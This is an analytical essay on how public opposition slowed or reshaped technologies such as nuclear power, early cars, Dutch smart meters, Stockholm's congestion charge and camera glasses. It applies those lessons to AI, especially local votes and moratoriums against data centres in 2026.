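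The rival explanation is that nuclear plants became too expensive and demand for electricity grew too slowly to justify them. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Longer construction cannot account for most of that increase, because at 10% interest, extending construction from five years to 12 multiplies the cost by only about 1.5. The rest must have come from inflation and from more expensive work.

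AI Impacts blames safety rules, which the NRC kept tightening. Changes during construction were especially damaging because builders had to alter plants they had already designed or partly built. LILCO gave the same explanation for most of Shoreham's extra cost. But state regulators attributed $1.4 billion of it, a quarter of the total, to mistakes by the company's managers, and made shareholders pay for them.

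Protesters may have helped bring about the stricter rules. Local opposition had already led to the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and activists from such fights went on to build national organisations. But AI Impacts is unsure whether activists deliberately used regulation to slow nuclear power, or whether the NRC had no incentive to get plants built.

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that American nuclear costs fell as companies built more plants, the usual pattern for a new technology, until about 1970, and then began to rise. The marches after Three Mile Island came too late to have started the rise, though they could have made it worse.

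Comparisons between countries also make it hard to blame American protesters for all of the rise in construction costs. Costs have risen in most countries since 1970, including France, though much more gradually there. South Korea is an exception, and it builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. A country's rules and methods seem to have made a large difference.

The evidence on demand is thinner. LILCO enlarged Shoreham in 1969 partly because it expected its customers to need more electricity. After the plant closed, state energy officials agreed with the company that Long Island would need no additional capacity until 2005. Shoreham may have contributed to the weak demand by raising rates, since LILCO's customers were paying the highest in the country. LILCO's experience may also not be typical of other utilities. But a long delay gives owners time to discover that they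 no longer need a plant, which makes the plant easier to abandon.

The evidence best supports a joint explanation for the United States. Rising costs made utilities stop starting new plants, regulation caused a large part of the rise, and protest contributed to the regulation and the delays by an amount nobody has measured. Cost is a weaker explanation for what happened to completed plants. The owners of Zwentendorf and Shoreham had already spent the money and wanted to start generating, but political opposition stopped them.

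### What countries gave up, and what AI Impacts concludes

AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year by getting a fifth of its electricity from nuclear plants instead of coal, if regulation allowed cheaper construction. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. But nuclear power would save little money directly compared with natural gas, which has already replaced much of the country's coal.

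AI Impacts cites a study by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha of Germany's closure of about half its nuclear plants. They put the annual cost at $1.6 billion in extra operating expenses, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths from air pollution, and the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents at about $0.2 billion a year. People who fear a rare catastrophe more than the economists did would put that benefit higher, but it would have to be many times larger to match the costs.

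AI Impacts concludes from these cases that politics can determine whether people use a technology, and that small groups can block single projects and build national movements from them. It also concludes that "technological development is not inevitable". The cases support a narrower claim, that deployment in a given country is not inevitable. In 2017, while Germany was closing its reactors, other countries were building 53, and China's nuclear output had grown by 23% in a year.

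Blocking deployment can nevertheless slow development. Builders usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Korzekwa argues that opposition and regulation reduced the number of nuclear plants, so the industry learned less and its costs stayed high. Predicting that nuclear power will be too expensive can therefore help make it so, just as a false report that an AI system has been adopted can lead firms to adopt it.

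Korzekwa expects some of this to carry over to AI, particularly the power of social norms, but he sees two important differences. Inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but they might struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine. And stopping half of all nuclear plants removes about half the risk, but stopping most dangerous AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger the whole world.

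### The return of nuclear power

Germans are again debating their exit from nuclear power, which once looked irreversible. In March 2026 the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed restarting reactors, and veterans of the anti-nuclear movement firmly opposed the idea, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代:不能再走回頭路* (2026). In June a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers told the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The group knows the plants well but is hardly neutral, and a technically feasible restart could still be too expensive.

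The revival has gone further in the United States, where technology companies are behind much of it because they want electricity for their data centres. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because of operating costs, according to Data & Society's *In Pennsylvania, a Nuclear Revival for an Uncertain AI Future*. In 2024 the owner announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft. Another company has been working to revive the Palisades plant in Michigan. Critics there call it a "zombie reactor", but Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Power Resurges, Absent a Strong Environmentalist Response* describes the opposition as weak.

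Fortune (2026) reports that Americans now fear data centres more than nuclear plants. A data centre's neighbours notice its noise, traffic and effect on their bills straight away, whereas a nuclear accident may never happen, and memories of the Cold War have faded. The comparison doesn't show that people have come to like nuclear power, since they may simply dislike having a data centre nearby more.

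A country can more easily reverse its rejection of nuclear power if it still has a reactor to restart. The reactor at Three Mile Island was still standing when a customer wanted its power. Workers finished dismantling the Shoreham reactor in 1994, so Long Island would have to build a new one. Austria would have to change its constitution to allow nuclear power.

The revival could also provoke new opposition. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the expansion serves AI companies almost exclusively, and that governments are using a supposed race with China to justify weaker safety standards. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that towns will not agree to host plants if they bear all the risks and get few of the economic benefits. Finding a permanent site for the waste remains a separate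 dispute. Because so much of the new demand comes from data centres, a campaign that blocks enough of them could leave some reactors without a customer.

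## How opposition changed technologies that later won approval

Suffolk County opposed any evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant, so LILCO could not have won the county over with a better one. Other opponents have objected to something a manufacturer or legislature could change. American farmers fought the car, Dutch senators rejected compulsory electricity meters, and most people in Stockholm opposed a charge for driving into the city. All three came into lasting use, two of them after substantial changes.

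### How farmers came to accept the car

In 1900 Albert Pope, then the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, predicted that the car would become "the universal means of transportation" (Flink, 1975, *The Car Culture*). He was largely right, but not about the cars of 1900, which were expensive, noisy and unreliable. Country people mostly saw them when rich city dwellers came out for a drive.

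Farmers called the car the "devil wagon". Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, report that cars killed chickens and made horses bolt, and that many farm women complained they could no longer drive a buggy safely. Farmers built and maintained the country roads, so they felt entitled to decide who used them. In 1909, some farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped 13 cars. Others ploughed up roads or strung barbed wire across them, and in Minnesota farmers shot a chauffeur in the back.

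Opponents also used the law. Counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars, and Vermont required someone to walk ahead of each car with a red flag. Around 1908, a wave of milder laws required motorists to slow down for horse-drawn vehicles, or stop if a horse seemed frightened. Flink thinks the rural opposition was local, brief and aimed more at motorists than at cars. Kline and Pinch found no national leadership either, but they found resistance in several states over nearly a decade.

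By then, manufacturers had sold cars to most of the city people who could afford a luxury model, so they began designing for the countryside. Some made "buggy cars" with wheels high enough to clear the hump in a rutted road. Others made touring cars with a removable back seat, which could be turned into small trucks. Ford's Model T, introduced in late 1908, was cheap and easy to repair, sat high off the ground and had a lot of power for its weight. The roads also improved.

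Farmers also modified cars themselves. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas advised readers of a farm paper to jack up the back of the car and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others powered washing machines this way. Six of the seven manufacturers that the paper asked in 1906 opposed the practice, mainly because it could damage the engine or gears. But around 1917 at least 22 other companies were selling kits that turned a car into a tractor. Ford discouraged the kits and sold farmers a purpose-built tractor and truck. Kanger and Schot (2016), in *User-made Immobilities*, likewise find that users helped create the American car system as producers and citizens as well as buyers.

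By 1920, 30% of farm households owned a car, compared with 24% of other households. *The Road to Autopia* tells of a government inspector who asked a farm woman why her family had bought a car before installing indoor plumbing. She replied, "Why, you can't go to town in a bathtub!"

The new designs addressed the complaint that the car was a rich man's toy, but they did little to stop cars from frightening horses. In a government survey published in 1915, women from seven states still criticised motorists, and some said the roads were too dangerous for a buggy. That problem presumably faded as fewer people drove horses. Farmers came to want the car even though part of their case against it had been correct. Critics had warned that cars would ruin country churches, one-room schools and general stores, and Kline and Pinch conclude that this objection disappeared because the countryside had changed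 just as the critics feared.

### Dutch electricity meters with a right to refuse

A smart meter records a household's energy use and sends the readings to the local grid company. In 2008 the Dutch government proposed to install one in every home. Anyone who refused would have risked a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, explain that the meters would have sent electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour. A stranger could work out from such data when people were at home, how many lived there and perhaps whether they observed Ramadan. Grid companies could also have cut off the supply remotely.

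The Dutch data protection authority objected to the first version. The minister then agreed that energy suppliers would need a customer's consent to receive the most detailed readings, though they would still get daily ones. This satisfied the authority and the lower house, but not the national consumers' association. It commissioned Cuijpers and Koops, law and technology researchers at Tilburg University, to test the plan against the European Convention on Human Rights. They concluded that the government had not shown a need for either the detailed readings or the compulsion. A display inside the home, for example, might help people save energy without sending any data out.

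In April 2009 the Senate refused to pass the legislation unless the government changed it. The senators had concerns besides privacy. In a speech published by the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch Senate), one of them pointed out that the minister herself no longer considered the promised 2% energy saving certain.

The revised law, which the Senate accepted in February 2011, let households keep their old meter, take a smart meter with remote reading switched off, accept a standard set of readings, or agree to more detailed ones. The standard readings could be used only for purposes such as the annual bill, a two-monthly summary of energy use and technical management of the grid. Cuijpers and Koops thought this met most of their concerns. Jaap-Henk Hoepman of Radboud University was less satisfied, and argues in Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!* that remote reading should have stayed off until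 a household asked for it.

Grid companies installed smart meters at almost 600,000 addresses in 2012 and 2013, and only 1.7% of households used their right to refuse one, according to the Minister van Economische Zaken's letter to parliament, *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie* (2014). Another 0.6% had remote reading switched off. The minister considered abolishing the right to refuse, but consultants calculated that this would cost €29 million, because companies would be installing expensive meters and then disabling their main function. The minister kept the right and also dropped the requirement that meters include a remote off switch.

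The companies began offering meters to everyone else in 2015. RVO's *Marktbarometer Aanbieding Slimme Meters* (2020), a government agency's survey of about 2,100 people recently offered a meter, found that 88% had accepted, 9% had refused and 3% had later had remote reading switched off. Refusal was probably rarer in the first phase because some of those households had asked for a smart meter or were moving into new homes. Only 9% of the people who refused in 2019 mentioned privacy, the objection that had stopped the original law, so fewer than one in a hundred of those offered a meter refused it for that reason. More of the people who refused cited news reports that the meters were unreliable.

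The Netherlands nearly completed its rollout of smart electricity meters even though people had a right to refuse them. By the end of 2024, 91% of the electricity meters in Dutch homes and small businesses were smart, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *Het fundament van onze maatschappij* (2025). ACER's *Smart meter roll-out across the EU-27 and Norway in 2024* (2025), which uses regulators' data, puts the share of Dutch households with smart meters at 90%, compared with 100% in Denmark, Italy and Sweden and 2% in Germany.

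These figures measure use better than approval. Households got a smart meter unless they objected, and many people probably never thought about it. The benefit was also small. In the first phase, households that received two-monthly summaries used 0.9% less gas, while the government had forecast 3.2%. The right to refuse may have worked mainly by removing the prospect of a prison sentence for declining a meter, which many people would resent even though few mind the meter itself.

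Since January 2026, households can no longer refuse to have an old analogue meter replaced. They can still have remote reading switched off or choose a digital meter and report the readings themselves, as the minister told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van den Berg (JA21)* (2026). The member who asked the question was worried about a new issue, an order for millions of meter parts from a Chinese company. The minister replied that the parts could not transmit data or cut off the power.

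### Stockholm's trial of a congestion charge

Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city in January 2006. Each crossing cost €1 to €2 depending on the time of day, up to €6 a day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a study of the first five years. Evenings and weekends were free.

The city's mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. But the mayor's party ran the national government, which needed the support of the small Green Party, and the Greens demanded a trial in return. According to *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, the resulting argument made the idea even less popular. Corporate Knights' *Toward car free cities* supplies most of the figures in this table.

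| When | Measure | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | Poll of city residents | 36% |
| September 2006, after the trial | City referendum | 53% |
| 2007 | Poll | 66% |

Another poll just before the trial found 43% in favour, so support had risen by between 10 and 17 points by the time of the referendum. The referendum result covers only the city. Fourteen of the surrounding municipalities, where many commuters live, held their own votes on a somewhat different question, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*. The charge stopped when the trial ended in July 2006 and became permanent in August 2007. More than ten years after the launch, it still had majority support, even among people who regularly paid it, as TransportXtra reports in *Introducing road user charge need not be political suicide*.

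The simplest explanation is that people saw the charge work. Car trips into and out of the inner city fell by 20%, and journeys became faster at once, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing Was Unpopular in Stockholm Until People Saw It in Action* (2017). Opponents had predicted a disaster, but one newspaper printed photographs of the same spot at rush hour before and during the trial, under the headline "Stockholmers, where are you?" Streetsblog NYC's *Letter from Sweden* (2024) adds that outlets that had condemned the charge began to champion it. Much of this account comes from Jonas Eliasson, who steered the scheme's introduction and has an interest in crediting its results, but the timing supports his explanation.

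Rationalization could have produced a similar rise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* uses Laurin's field studies to predict that New York's drivers would think slightly better of a congestion charge once it began, whatever it did to their commute. But people in her earlier experiments resisted restrictions that might fail. Stockholm's charge should therefore have provoked resistance throughout its trial, because it had an end date and faced a referendum. If people were rationalizing the charge, they were doing so because it was in force, even though it might not last.

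Gothenburg provides a rough test because it introduced a similar charge in 2013 but had much less congestion to relieve. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support rose after the charge began in both Stockholm and Gothenburg. Traffic fell in Gothenburg too, so its residents may have noticed some benefit, but faster journeys are unlikely to explain the whole increase in support there. Some of it probably came from rationalization or from people getting used to paying.

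Some drivers also adjust their habits by finding another route, taking the bus or driving outside charging hours, and so pay less than they had expected. But people still seem to notice the cost, since support in the two cities slipped slightly after officials revised the charges.

The use of the revenue is the least convincing explanation for the change in residents' opinion in 2006. Under Swedish law the charge was a tax, so the money went to the national government, and Corporate Knights reports that opponents used this as an argument against the charge. Later, the possibility of charging drivers influenced national planning for roads and railways. That may have given politicians a reason to keep the charge, but it can hardly have changed residents' minds within a few months.

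### What the cases have in common

In all three cases, opponents raised a specific objection and got a response, and people could judge the result and reject it if they disliked it. A farmer could go on using a horse, a Dutch household could keep its old meter, and Stockholm's voters could end the congestion charge. None of the cases fits this pattern perfectly. A farmer could decline to buy a car but could not avoid other people's cars. The Dutch smart meters brought little visible benefit. In Stockholm, the concessions were the trial and the vote, while the charge hardly changed.

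An objection has to be specific for anyone to know how to meet it. The Dutch senators objected to compulsion and to detailed readings, so the government could make the meters voluntary and restrict the readings. It could not have done much for someone who simply distrusted modern technology. Letting people refuse a technology also provides evidence of how popular it is. When 98% of households accept a meter that they may refuse, their consent means more than it would if refusal were a crime, even if some of them accepted it without reading the letter.

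The technologies in these cases all stayed in use, however, so the cases cannot show how often concessions fail. The European Union's labels for genetically modified food also addressed a specific complaint, but supermarkets kept excluding the food, and shoppers had little reason to want it. Farmers, by contrast, wanted to get to town, and people in Stockholm wanted less traffic, so a concession could be enough to win their support.

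### Camera glasses after Google Glass

Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a small screen and a camera. Google began selling it to early users in 2013 for $1,500 and stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015. Many people disliked that a wearer could film them without their knowledge. The high price and limited uses also hurt sales, so the privacy objection was not necessarily why Google withdrew it.

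The industry mostly failed with smart glasses for about a decade, according to *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans* (Klosowski, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Then Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley models, which now come with AI, began to sell beyond a niche market.

The old objection has returned with AI glasses, which can film people nearby, often without their knowledge (PYMNTS, *Governments Draw the Line on Where AI Glasses Can Go*, 2026). The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026) reports that more than 70 people, including some whom the glasses recorded, have sued Meta over intimate and sensitive images. New York has banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts (Constantin, *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*, 2026), and Parvez's *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (2026) reports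 bans in schools and theatres as well. Kimery's *Australia, Europe and US move to restrict smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026) describes regulators moving from warnings to restrictions.

Meta has made some concessions. Its glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, and in 2026 Meta made it harder to tamper with, but the light helps bystanders only if they see it and know what it means. Meta also introduced a model that plays audio but cannot take photographs or video (discussed in Atallah, 2026, *Will Ray-Ban Meta's new audio-only glasses be enough to ease privacy concerns?*). That model removes the camera problem, but only for people near someone who chose it. Constantin reports that Meta was meanwhile testing glasses with always-on "super-sensing", which would make the original worry worse.

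So far, the makers of camera glasses have mostly outlasted the objection to them. The same complaint returned when the glasses did, which suggests that the makers had not resolved it. Rising sales show that more people want to wear the glasses, but the complaint comes from bystanders. A Dutch household could refuse a smart meter, whereas a person on a train cannot refuse to be in view of a stranger's glasses. Bans in courts and schools protect bystanders in a few places.

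The public could still come to accept camera glasses, as it did cars, if enough bystanders buy a pair and stop complaining. A farm family that bought a car could get to town quickly and no longer had to drive a nervous horse among other people's cars. But owning camera glasses does not help anyone tell whether someone else's pair is recording.

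## Where opposition can slow or stop AI

Opposition to a technology can succeed where somebody has the power to refuse it. New York's court officials could keep camera glasses out of every courtroom, while a train passenger cannot keep a stranger's pair out of the carriage. Opponents of genetically modified food, nuclear plants and compulsory smart meters also won where somebody had the power to refuse. Their cases suggest five conditions that help opposition succeed, and AI data centres meet them much better than AI models do.

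### What successful opponents had

Above all, opponents need access to a veto point. Without one, they may have good reasons to object but no way to slow or stop a technology. European campaigners could pressure a few supermarket chains, and Suffolk County could refuse to help with an evacuation plan, but the Luddites had no comparable leverage.

Opposition is also more likely to succeed when a substitute costs little. Supermarkets could buy ordinary soya and Germany could burn coal, but France had little fuel of its own and kept building reactors. People also give up a technology more readily when they see no benefit from it. Shoppers saw none from weedkiller-tolerant soya, whereas farmers who hated the car could see that it would get them to town.

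People organise more easily against harm that is local or visible. The winegrowers at Wyhl feared for their own vineyards, and they knew their neighbours. Finally, opposition is more likely to succeed when the people who can block a technology have little to lose by blocking it. A medical ethics committee that refuses a vaccine trial rarely gets blamed for the deaths that follow.

The table rates five areas of AI against these conditions. The ratings are judgments, and the conditions come from a small number of well-known cases.

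| Area | Veto point within reach | Cheap substitute | Benefits hard to see | Local or visible harm | Blocking costs little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| AI in schools | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Workplace AI | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI in consumer products | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Model development | No | No | Partly | No | No |

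A town that turns down a data centre gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but its residents can still use ChatGPT, because the computing can happen hundreds of miles away. Refusing AI costs more at work, where an employer that rejects it may lose business to a competitor and workers who strike over it lose their wages. Anyone can decline to buy a consumer AI product, but only its maker or a government can withdraw it from everyone, and satisfied users will object.

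Ordinary people can do little to stop a company from training a new model. A national government could, but it would worry about falling behind its rivals. The dangers that people associate with more capable models are also harder to see than a building site. But companies need data centres to train models, and people may have a vote on whether those are built.

### Votes and moratoriums on data centres

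Most Americans do not want a data centre near them. Seven in ten opposed having one near their home in a June 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks local disputes over energy and data centres, as Fortune (2026) reports. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure. In a survey of people who voted in November, about three in four opposed a new data centre in their community, according to Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*

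Some of these people like AI. In the ABC News poll, 42% of Americans called it good for society. If the same share of the November voters thought so, at least 17% of them must have held that view while opposing a data centre nearby.

Voters who oppose data centres do so mostly for local reasons. They worry about water, electricity, land, pressure on the grid, and noise from cooling systems and generators (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Fortune cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade.

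Local governments passed 173 moratoriums on new data centres in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). Some places now act before anyone has applied to build. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, just across the Minnesota border. Harpersville, Alabama, paused building for six months because developers had approached its neighbours. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no specific proposal, but imposed a moratorium until 2031 to protect its water supply.

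If one town refuses a developer, the developer may try the next town, which then has a reason to adopt its own moratorium. Moratoriums could therefore spread from town to town, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

Legislators in 14 states also proposed statewide moratoriums on data centres in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. New York imposed a moratorium in July. Its legislature had passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own, according to Hughes's *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026). Her order blocks new large data centres for up to a year to protect the environment and the grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide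 moratorium on data centers* explains that officials will use the time to write rules. Developers may then be able to build under those rules, so for now the order only delays construction.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections to the electricity grid and ordered an audit. The pause affected requests for nearly 50 gigawatts, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. One gigawatt can power a medium-sized city.

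On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trapnell reports that they chose some form of restriction or ban in all but one. Kump cites an early count by the election website Ballotpedia, in which voters backed a ban or pause in 38 of the 41 contests, and by more than 70% in 28 of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the results reflected anger over utility costs and pollution.

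Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and several other towns banned data centres altogether. Some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory. Opposition also crossed party lines. Kump reports that at least 65% of the volunteers in one Ohio campaign group were longtime Republicans.

It is less clear whether data centres decide elections for higher office. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that they consistently did. Two months later, Texans elected Gina Hinojosa as governor and James Talarico as senator. Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*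 (Ruddock, 2026). Both candidates also campaigned on other issues, so their victories do not show how much data centres affected the vote.

### How much building opponents have stopped

Several organisations count the projects that opponents have stopped, and their totals differ widely. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) uses public records and financial information to count projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Data Center Watch also counts delays. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) explains that Relae, a climate company formerly known as Carbon Direct, counts projects that community opposition stopped. RegLayer, which tracks regulation, counts major projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused.

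| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Includes delays? | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Yes | 75 | $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January–March | No | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Relae | July–September | No | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | No | Not given | $130 billion |
| RegLayer | January to mid-October | Yes | 47 | Not given |
| Heatmap | January to mid-October | No | 107 | At least $260 billion (to September) |

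The trend is also hard to measure. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports that Heatmap Pro counted six cancellations in 2024 and 25 in 2025. By October 2026, Heatmap's *America’s AI Boom Is Coming Apart* (2026) put the 2025 figure at 108, probably because its researchers had found more cases or widened their search. There were 107 cancellations in 2026 by mid-October. At that rate, the year will end with about 135, only a quarter more than in 2025. The value of cancelled projects has risen much faster. Heatmap found that developers cancelled more investment in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

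Relae's count of data center cancellations, which at least compares the same months in both years, more than doubled from seven to 16. Local governments blocked 11 of the 16 projects, seven through formal denials and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

Withdrawals are harder to attribute to opponents. Project Jarvis, near Port St. Lucie in Florida, would have used up to one gigawatt and brought as much as $13.5 billion in investment. Its developers offered to build their own water facilities and set the buildings far enough back that drivers wouldn't see them, according to Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026). They lost a planning board vote anyway, and withdrew four months later, after the state's governor proposed regulating AI. Local opposition hurt the project, but the developers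 may also have feared the proposed rules.

A local vote against a data centre does not always stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it. Heatmap's data suggests that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026. The rest either survived or were still undecided.

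The $260 billion in cancellations is not directly comparable with the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026 on data centres and AI, because a data centre's cost is usually spread over several years and not all the cancelled projects belonged to those companies. Many proposals might have failed without any opposition. Heatmap reports that analysts who spoke to the Financial Times considered only 35% of planned data centres "credible". But only about 60% of projects disclose their cost, so Heatmap thinks its total is too low.

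Electricity demand is a better measure of lost computing. The projects that developers cancelled in the first quarter would have used at least 3.5 gigawatts, or about one gigawatt for every $12 billion. At that rate, the $260 billion in cancelled projects would have used roughly 22 gigawatts. CIO Dive cites an estimate by the research firm Wood Mackenzie that American projects in the pipeline totalled 241 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with a third of that in active development. The cancellations would equal about 9% of the whole pipeline, or 27% of the part in active development if all the cancelled projects were in it. An order by the governor of Texas held up more than twice as much as local opponents had cancelled in nine months.

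### Whether a blocked data centre moves elsewhere

Suppose a company wants ten data centres and opponents defeat half of its proposals. If it can find 20 suitable sites, it can propose all 20 and still build ten. The ten defeats will add delay and expense, but the company will have all the computing it wanted. If it can find only 16 sites, it will build eight.

In general, a company that wants *K* data centres, has *S* suitable sites and loses a share *p* of its proposals will build the smaller of *K* and *S* × (1 − *p*). Whether construction is limited by the number of data centres the company wants or by the number of sites left after rejections cannot be inferred from a count of cancellations. The count may even rise because developers propose extra sites, expecting to lose some.

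The industry argues that there are still enough sites. American spending on data centres rose to $49.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 22% in a year, according to federal figures reported by Industrial Info Resources. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that opponents disrupted $68 billion of projects in the same quarter. The largest cloud companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects in October despite state restrictions, according to *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026). Uko also quotes President Trump as saying that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", which assumes that the investment will go to their neighbours.

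The spending figures are weaker evidence than they look. Spending could have risen by more than 22% without the opposition. Much of the money also went to data centres that local governments had approved before the wave of moratoriums in 2026, so any effect of those moratoriums may take a year or two to appear.

A better argument for the industry is that shortages of power and electrical equipment hold back construction more than opposition does. An expert quoted by CIO Dive says they are still the main cause of delays. More than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open worldwide in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while the research firm Sightline was tracking only nine cancellations. If a transformer shortage limits how many data centres the country can finish each year, opponents can defeat many surplus proposals without reducing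 that number.

The opposing case is that computing capacity is so scarce that any loss does harm. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that the main data centre markets had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, of which only 1.4% was vacant. That leaves about 0.15 gigawatts, less than a sixth of what Project Jarvis alone would have used. Vincent adds that local approvals now constrain building, as power and fibre connections already did. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that up to half of the capacity planned for that year could be late. Companies therefore cannot count on other projects to replace lost capacity quickly.

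Both sides can be right about different sites. Because power is scarce, the effect of a local veto depends on whether the site has a grid connection. A veto is nearly worthless where there is no access to power, since a data centre could not have opened there for years anyway. It can be very damaging if the site has a connection, because such sites are much harder to replace and the developer may have to start again in another queue for electricity. The trackers do not separate these two kinds of site, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

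There is even less evidence on where blocked projects go. Vincent reports that Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia in data centre construction, but cheaper land or better access to power could explain that. Kump argues that the buildings go "wherever saying no isn't an option". If so, local vetoes may push data centres, with their noise and pollution, from richer towns to places with less political power. Nobody seems to have systematically tracked how many cancelled projects reappeared under another name or in another county.

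Developers can avoid a town's moratorium more easily than a state's, and a national one would leave them only foreign sites. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) identifies states that could be next to pause data centers. If enough large states acted together, the number of suitable sites could fall below what the industry needs. Moratoriums in a few hundred towns are unlikely to have that effect if they cover few of the sites with power.

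Even a shortage of computing power might not slow the development of new models. A company could reserve its data centres for training and raise the price of its chatbots or limit their use. Residents who vote against a data centre because they fear advanced AI might therefore only make everyday AI more expensive.

### Schools that restrict AI

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, restricted pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils.

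A school district can ban AI more easily than most other opponents can. It decides what happens in its own classrooms, and teachers already know how to teach without chatbots. It also has no direct competitor that would quickly take its pupils. Some parents may worry that children who don't practise with AI will struggle to find work, but any harm would appear years later and be hard to trace to the ban.

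The district has stopped its own deployment of AI, but the ban covers only part of pupils' lives. A 12-year-old who cannot use a chatbot in class may still use one for homework, so some of the use may move from school to home.

Even so, the restriction could relieve some of the pressure to use AI that the German pupils described. If nobody can use AI for classwork, a pupil who abstains is at no disadvantage there. Teachers could extend the effect by giving more weight to classwork and less to homework.

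School bans can also be short-lived. New York City blocked ChatGPT on its school networks in January 2023 and lifted the block four months later, after officials decided pupils needed to learn about the technology. The new ban may last longer because it comes when far more people use AI and more Americans are worried about it, but a district can still easily reverse its policy.

### Reversals at work and in consumer products

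Workers have had the most success when an employer needed something only they could provide. Hollywood studios could not make new scripted shows for long without writers, who stayed on strike for nearly five months in 2023. The contract that ended the strike barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and made them disclose when they gave writers AI-produced material. Writers could still choose to use AI if the studio agreed.

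The writers lost months of income during the strike. A union can sometimes get a result at less expense to its members by showing that an employer has misjudged what AI can do. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal and argued that call volumes were rising. The next month the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

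The bank still pursued AI, announcing a partnership with OpenAI that same month. Its reversal also depended on the system failing to replace the workers. If the software could handle the calls well, a union would have a weaker argument and would need a contract or a law to protect the jobs.

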